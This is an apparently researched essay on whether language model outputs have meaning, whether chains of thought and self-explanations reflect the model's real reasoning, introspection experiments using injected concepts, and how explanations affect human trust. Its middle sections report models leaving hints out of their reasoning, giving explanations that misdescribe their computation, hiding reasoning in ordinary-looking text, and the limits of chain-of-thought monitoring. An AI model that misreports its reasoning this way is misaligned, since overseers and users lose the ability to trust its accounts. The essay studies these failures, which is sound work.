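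The most demanding accounts of meaning require intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain kinds of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a chatbot's directions to the station are meaningless even when they get a traveller there. But this would not show whether the chatbot could find another route if a road were closed.

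Other philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think that a name refers to a person because of a chain of uses that leads back to the naming. So someone can talk about a physicist while knowing almost nothing about physics or being wrong about what the physicist did. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer in this way if the model belongs to a linguistic community with the right history. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others do. Some defenders reply that a model's design can replace this intention, and others drop the requirement. Even if they are right, this account makes reference so easy that referring is little evidence of understanding.

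Conceptual role accounts hold that meaning lies in the relations between concepts. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such thing exists. Text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate, so on this view a model can learn a great deal of meaning from text alone and can have partial understanding. Millière and Buckner object that the original version of the theory also required links to perception and action, and that statistical correlations may only imitate the relations that matter. Under the Manhattan test, a model that allows different turns after two routes to the same corner has not mastered the role of a place on a map, even if it uses the street's name well.

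Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal state represents something in the world if training selected that state for carrying information about that thing. Predicting text seems to select only for information about text. But when developers train a model further to give answers that people judge accurate, they select for states that help it get the facts right. On this account, a chatbot may represent the world even if the model it started from did not, and a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor enough for this.

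Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Cappelen and Dever argue that people are right to say that chatbots answer questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. This view is the most favorable to current models. It also makes their internal workings largely irrelevant, so it has trouble explaining what is missing from Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

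These positions can be combined. Søgaard (2025) counts sixteen possible combinations of answers about whether the basic model's or the chatbot's words have meaning, what kind of meaning they have, and what causes it. Only five of these combinations had defenders. Søgaard argues for another, in which the words of both have meaning. This meaning includes both the words' relations to other words and what they refer to, and it has causes inside and outside the model.

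People disagree about the word "reasoning" in the same way. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer a conclusion, a person must take the premises to justify it. If language models have no beliefs, they cannot reason in this sense, however good their proofs are. Others count a process as reasoning if it applies a general rule regardless of the subject, as a person does in concluding "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Researchers can test for this by examining a model's computations. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments in short computer programs, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later developed a mechanism that worked for any names and values. They also report that language models can form a general mechanism for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but that what the models have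 learned about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false, as also happens in people.

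## Whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Tracing how a language model reached one short answer can take researchers hours, while asking the model for an explanation takes seconds. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Explanations and chains of thought both read like reports of how the model worked, and people often treat them that way.

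Someone who takes a model's stated reasoning to be its real reasoning assumes that the text helped cause the answer, that it mentions every influence that mattered, and that it correctly describes the steps inside the model. Any of these assumptions can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a model sees a note saying that the answer is C, writes a bad argument for C without mentioning the note, and then answers C because of the argument. The argument helped cause the answer, but it misdescribes how the model arrived at C because it leaves out the note. Or suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Someone then asks how it found the answer, and it replies that Dallas is in Texas. The reply correctly describes a step that researchers found inside the model, but it comes too late to affect the answer and leaves out the direct link from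 Dallas to Austin that may also have contributed.

### Carrying the one

A model's stated reasoning can also mention every influence on its answer and still get the steps wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit.

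Together these two results determine the sum, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For example, if the first path narrows the sum to a number from 88 to 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5 from 6 + 9, the answer must be 95.

When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The researchers found that it used a different method, even though the one it describes is correct and its explanation mentions both numbers, the only parts of the question that mattered. Someone who believed the explanation would look for the wrong mistakes. They would expect answers like 85, from forgetting to carry the 1, when an estimate that is too high could instead give 105.

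Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Training did not require the model's explanations to match the way it calculates.

### Cutting and altering the text

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain can affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does by altering the text. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant with 175 billion weights and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging about four sentences each. They then kept none of the sentences in each chain, then the first one, then the first two and so on, and each time had the model answer from what was left.

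Let p(t) be the share of answers that match the original answer when the model sees only a fraction t of the text. The score is roughly

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - p(t)\big)\, dt$$

A score near zero means that the model would have given the same answer with hardly any of its written reasoning. In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the altered reasoning gave the second figure as 20%, the tested model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

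| Test | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra but fewer than 10% in school science, where the model could usually answer correctly without it. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

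Lanham and colleagues also looked for reasoning hidden from the reader. Replacing the written reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply using the extra tokens for unwritten calculations. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its benefit did not depend on a code in the wording. These results are reassuring about that one model, but Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have shown that language models can encode hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

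On most of the tests, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. We would expect this if a model relies on that reasoning mainly when it can't do the task without it.

### When the task is too hard to do without writing

The best defence of written reasoning is based on this pattern. When a problem needs more computation than a transformer can do for one token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so its answer depends on information in the text.

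*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer more as tasks get harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. On school maths, it usually continued as if the altered step weren't there.

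The three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed numbers in the school maths problems but inserted misleading statements in the others. They therefore tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements in school maths caused errors in 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic caused errors in 64.5%. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty, which seems too strong. Misleading statements in the harder arithmetic caused errors in less than a quarter of cases, so the kind of change evidently matters too.

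The 40.9% may also be too high. Two people checked a sample of these errors by hand and judged that in 40% of one group, the model had ignored the altered step and gone wrong for some other reason. The contrast with school maths is still large enough to remain after correcting for this. A second small model showed the same trend. In a third, trained on the output of a reasoning model, altered steps caused fewer errors and the trend was weaker.

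This matters to developers who hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Jia and Mu are pessimistic about this, since the text may be irrelevant on easy tasks, and on hard ones the model may act on a bad step before anyone can stop it. But the second problem is one of timing, because the text would still show the kind of bad step a monitor should look for.

The defence covers only the first of the three assumptions. A model's answer may depend on its written steps even if those steps omit something else that influenced the answer.

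### Hints that go unmentioned

Testing whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its answer requires an influence that the researchers control. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added one to the prompt, for example by arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. This systematically changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention the influence.

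In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, mention the hints they use. They tried six kinds of hint and counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omission. When the researchers rewarded models in training for answers that exploited a hint, the models learned to use it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

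Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint said | Share of cases in which the text acknowledged it |
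|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and the rate at which it acknowledged hints rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the difference between the studies may not mean that models have become more open since 2025. Young gives three likely reasons for the rise: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the new study counted more things as an acknowledgment. The measured rate also depends about as much on the choice of judge as on the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the texts to get the 74.8% figure, while a combination of keyword searches and three other models gave 94.8% for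 the same texts.

Comparisons within the new study are more reliable. DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged hints more often than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B, regardless of which judge did the counting. This is some evidence of improvement, though it comes from only two families of models. Model size explained almost none of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints.

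Most users never read the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks this suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, users who read only the final answer usually don't learn about the hint.

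Planted hints are artificial, and a model that often acknowledges them may not acknowledge other influences. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models also leave out influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and others in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Reasons about X and Y can't account for both answers, so something else must have affected at least one.

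### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Many researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt that influenced the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an incomplete account with a false one. No readable text could list everything that happens in a network, and a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still have helped produce the answer.

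They tested this on three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. They then replaced the unfaithful ones with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the text had influenced those answers. They also separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the part that bypasses it. Some of the effect passed through texts that never mentioned the hint, as in the imagined case of the bad argument for C.

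Their other main result is less persuasive. They had the models answer each question many times and asked how likely it was that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion and one of the models, the probability reached about 0.9 with 16 attempts. But it would do so even if each text mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, since

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

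This shows the model can mention the hint, but it doesn't make the single text a user reads any more complete. More attempts hardly helped for hints in data tags or marked with black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. But for an auditor, the omission may be the whole problem. An auditor who wants to know whether a model follows the opinions of important people can't find out from a plausible argument that never mentions the professor's opinion in the hint.

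Researchers have to look inside a model to check whether it describes its steps correctly. Anthropic reports that when Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its features included one for the square root of 64, the intermediate step it had written down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. This is only weak evidence that no calculation took place, because their tool captures only a fraction of what the model computes. They found stronger evidence of a mismatch when the prompt included a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

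### What people say about themselves

People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely by relying on general beliefs about what would make someone act that way, much as an onlooker would.

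Language models' explanations closely resemble the shoppers'. The shoppers did not mention an influence that the experimenters could see, just as the models did not mention hints. A model that says it carried the one is giving the explanation we would expect from a person.

Researchers can check a model's account of its reasoning more directly than a person's. Psychologists have to infer the process behind a person's choice from behaviour, whereas researchers can record and change every activation in a network. They can therefore create an internal state, ask the model about it and check whether its reply matches.

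### Reporting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind from 2025 on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a direction v for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this direction to the activations h in one layer while the model answered a question,

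$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes when asked whether it detected an injected concept, named the right concept, and said yes before writing the concept's word. A model that had already written the word could have noticed the oddity by reading its own output. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its successes.

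Naming an injected concept is less impressive than detecting that something was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that adding a "bread" direction to a late layer will unsurprisingly make the model say "bread". It is harder to explain in the same way how the model can tell whether anything was added. Lindsey also warns that the model's descriptions of how the injection felt may be made up, because the experiment can't check them. A model that detects an injected concept may still be unable to say how it adds two numbers.

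In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". Neither model reported an injection in trials without one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

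Qwen's answers to the control questions are a reason to be cautious about its self-reports. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so a readiness to say yes doesn't fully explain the effect. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

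In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) test whether models detect the injection itself or only that they are in an unusual state. In the original design, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a correct "yes" could be a response to either. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

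Singh's team could not test Claude this way, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Lindsey had injected an unrelated concept while Claude models read a sentence, and found that they could name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they don't simply confuse injections with text. But that experiment didn't include the kind of misleading prompts that fooled the open models. Singh and colleagues claim only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

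A model that doesn't report an injection may still be able to detect it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported only 0.3% of injections by default. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With that document in the prompt, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine possible concepts had been injected. Perfect identification would carry 3.17 bits if the concepts were equally likely, so the model had some access to the content, but far from full access.

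In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected concepts at one of ten positions in a text and asked models to say where. In three families of models, they found one small group of attention heads (separate attention steps within a layer) that affects whether the model reports a change, and another in a later layer that helps select the position. This is a mechanism for reporting changes, but it may not involve the model representing its own states. Singh and colleagues note that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, and often be right.

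## Whether explanations correct what people believe

Someone can read a faithful explanation and still have a false belief about the system afterward. Researchers can measure faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model, but to find out whether explanations correct misconceptions, they have to test what people believe and do after seeing them.

### Actual reasons and good reasons

Freiesleben and König distinguish explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. They credit the philosopher Krishnan with showing that the two can differ. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) also challenges the widespread view that machine learning has an important black-box problem.

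The program that recognised horses relied on a source tag, although the animal's head and legs would have been good reasons for the label "horse". A heatmap highlighting the head would have looked more convincing than one highlighting the tag, but it would have hidden the fault.

Developers who judge a method by whether its pictures look right will therefore tend to end up with justifications. Freiesleben and König complain that many papers show heatmaps highlighting the parts of an object that a person would look at, as if this proved that the network uses those parts too. The heatmaps of randomised networks that still showed bird outlines would pass that test. In the extreme case, an "explainer" has access only to a single prediction from the model, so it can only give reasons that would support that prediction. People often explain their own behaviour this way, but Freiesleben and König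 don't accept this as an excuse for lower standards.

If a chatbot justifies its answer with a valid argument from true premises, the answer is true, however the model arrived at it. But the reader can't use that argument to predict when the model will be wrong.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

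Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). Thirty people used it to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
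|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad it recommended for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These numbers are only suggestive, because each group had ten people and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. Later studies have had mixed results. In one, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human rather than a machine.

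A larger experiment tested what people had learned as well as how they felt. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people at what age hypothetical Americans should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. During ten practice cases, one group read useful explanations of the right answers, another read empty ones and a third read none. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

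People who had read useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people who had read empty explanations or none. Those who had read empty explanations did no better than those who had read none, yet they were just as satisfied as those who had read useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a related experiment with chess puzzles, also found that people who read useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied but performed differently. In that experiment, however, empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation.

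Developers who ask users whether an explanation was satisfying cannot tell from the answers whether the users learned anything. This is a serious problem because such questionnaires are a common way to evaluate explanations, according to several reviews cited by Shymanski and colleagues.

### True details about an unfair model

Accurate information can mislead people too. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Predicting that everyone passes would be right in 94.8% of cases, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

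Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. The shortest display gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the prestigious university where the model was developed. A longer one added statistics about the model's accuracy. The longest also showed how the candidate's grades and other details compared with everyone else's, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. All of this information was true, but it didn't reveal the rule.

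People who saw the longest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported more trust in the model than people who saw the shortest display. They were less likely to notice a problem with race or gender, which 12 of the 28 people with the shortest display mentioned. Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close to part of it.

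The longest display probably encouraged people to believe, falsely, that the model used a candidate's grades and class rank, because it showed them next to the prediction. Correll and colleagues chose the details with this in mind, and they left out the importance scores that would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. Their experiment shows how a selective explanation can affect readers, but it doesn't show that a complete one would fail. The effect on judgements of fairness was weaker than the effect on trust. Of four questions about bias and ethics, only the one about race showed a significant difference between the groups.

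### A warning that clinicians missed

An explanation that exposes a model's fault should make people trust the model less. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a test of this idea with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions and viewed chest X-rays of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

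They worked on two cases alone and were right about 73.0% of the diagnoses. They then saw six cases with predictions from an AI model, three from an ordinary version and three from a version with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of what the model had relied on. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
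|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, but that this was "surprisingly not the case".

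Clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only its predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible. But even 7.2 points would make up for less than two thirds of the damage the biased model did. Most of that damage was a loss of specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses that patients didn't have.

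One likely reason the heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise the model's bias is that nearly 67% of the participants, according to Healthcare Dive, did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not why they are bad evidence. Clinicians had to work that out themselves, by knowing that bone density reveals little about the lungs but a lot about a patient's age, and that the model might be using age as a shortcut. The researchers suggested that training or written descriptions might work better than pictures.

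Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

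Explanations can increase trust much more than accuracy. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people trained to mark brief disturbances in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI system with explanations at 8.8 on average, compared with 7.3 for the same kind of system without explanations and 8.4 for their own scoring. At least one participant trusted the system with explanations despite performing poorly with it.

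*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarises three studies of people who used AI to decide which mushrooms were safe to pick. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. This suggests that people can learn from explanations of this kind, despite the failures in medicine.

Like doctors, people with expertise in AI can misread explanations. Correll and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-described AI experts habitually misinterpreted explanation methods or failed to understand them.

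### Arguments for an answer

Language models explain themselves in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap but can also be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. The same year, Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on answers, right or wrong, while showing sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

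Trust alone is a poor measure of whether an explanation works, because people should trust right answers and reject wrong ones. A better measure is the gap

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

An explanation that makes every answer more convincing raises both probabilities and can leave the gap unchanged.

Palod and colleagues measured both probabilities with questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group. The last column gives the share of responses that rated the text helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer:

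| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| R1's own chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. Their figures don't fully support this. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 6 points with no explanation, 16 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either two-sided arguments or R1's chain of thought. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the chain of thought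 accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments, which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point difference is no larger than its standard error. The result justifies a bigger experiment but not yet a redesign of chatbots.

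The ratings in the last column reveal more about what people believe. Readers found the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, but these were justifications that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote after R1 had answered, and they could not show how R1 got there. Readers found R1's chain of thought least helpful, even though it was the only text R1 wrote on its way to the answer and the nearest thing they had to an explanation.

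Experts may do better, because they can check an argument against what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone. The rest received a diagnosis from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

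Part of this advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they compared only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, though this left fewer cases.

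Spitzer and colleagues' view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes has little support in how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the answer alone. With the ranked list, they followed the wrong first choice in 80.0%. Naming alternatives therefore does not have the same effect as arguing against an answer, and ranking them may even make the first one look more certain.

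Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written accounts of the SHAP scores. Such accounts had scored between 4 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work, but they did not make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks. In one task, they seemed to make the judges worse at noticing unreliable forecasts. This suggests that an explanation can score well for quality without being useful, but it is only indirect evidence about people.

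### Deciding what an explanation is for

Freiesleben and König want developers to decide what an explanation method is for, then test whether it serves that purpose. If a method is supposed to help engineers find faults, engineers should test it by using it to look for faults. If it is supposed to show applicants how to get a loan, researchers should check whether people who follow its advice would get one. This also lets researchers compare methods fairly, because methods with the same purpose can be tested the same way.

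A stated purpose doesn't guarantee that readers will end up with true beliefs, however. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list five purposes:

- getting people to accept and adopt a system;
- justifying individual decisions;
- revealing mistaken reasoning;
- improving the model;
- helping people learn over the long term.

A placebo explanation can work very well for getting people to accept a decision. A company that wants this acceptance from its customers has little reason to choose an explanation that reveals mistakes. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that truthfully tells a rejected woman she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, but does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

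Freiesleben and König reject the goal of persuading people to trust a model, and say that the field should dismiss methods that serve a morally questionable purpose. Someone would have to enforce this ethical rule, and it does not follow from asking developers to name a purpose.

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define a method as explaining a system only if it leads a particular group of people to understand it, so researchers should evaluate the method by what those people understand. They also describe degrees of understanding. Someone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp can use the lamp, but someone who knows about circuits can also work out why it stays dark. By their definition, Eiband's placebos explained nothing, although most people who read them felt that they had understood.

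Freiesleben and König see a risk in relying on readers alone to judge explanations. Researchers first have to establish, through conceptual and mathematical work, which candidates explain the model at all. Otherwise, a study of which explanation people understand best may find only the most readable of several false ones, as the ratings of DeepSeek-V3's arguments illustrate.

### Saying how to read it

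A second proposal is to tell readers what an explanation means. Freiesleben and König ask developers to state when their method works, how its settings affect the result, and what actions it can guide. For heatmaps, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the question the map answers. "Why a husky?", "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "Why a dog?" can all have different answers. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without being a reason to call the animal a dog rather than a cat.

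They also propose tests to match. For the question about the shih-tzu, a program blacks out the highlighted pixels in steps, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and records

$$p_{\text{shih-tzu}}(x_\alpha) - p_{\text{husky}}(x_\alpha)$$

where x_α is the photograph without the top fraction α of highlighted pixels. If the map has found what separates the two breeds, this difference should rise as the pixels disappear. The usual test records only how the score for "husky" changes, so it can reward a map of general dog features.

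This test improves on a heatmap alone because it makes the claim behind the heatmap precise enough to be proved wrong. But blacked-out photographs look unlike anything in the training data, and Freiesleben and König warn against judging models on such inputs. The test also examines only the network, not how people respond to the heatmap. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heatmaps whose meaning the researchers considered obvious, so even a clearly labelled map might not change what people do.

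### Testing with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a model whose workings they know. Correll and colleagues knew that their model used only race and gender, so they could count how many people discovered this. Jabbour's team likewise knew that one of its models was biased. Haufe's group tested the scores themselves the same way, using data in which one variable only cancels noise. Such tests supply the ground truth that Freiesleben and König find missing from most benchmarks.

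One objection to testing explanations with planted faults is that these faults are simpler than natural ones. A method that reveals a one-line rule may miss a bias spread over thousands of weights, so success in such a test is weak evidence that the method will work on a large model. Failure is more informative, because readers who cannot find a crude planted fault are unlikely to find a subtle one.

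### Checking the system instead

Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. They describe trust as a feeling of confidence that may come from familiarity or a sense of understanding, whereas reliance rests on consistent performance that others can verify. They would replace post-hoc explanations with checks by experts, who would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about what happens inside it. Philosophers call a related view reliabilism, which *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) discusses as a rival to explainable AI in medicine.

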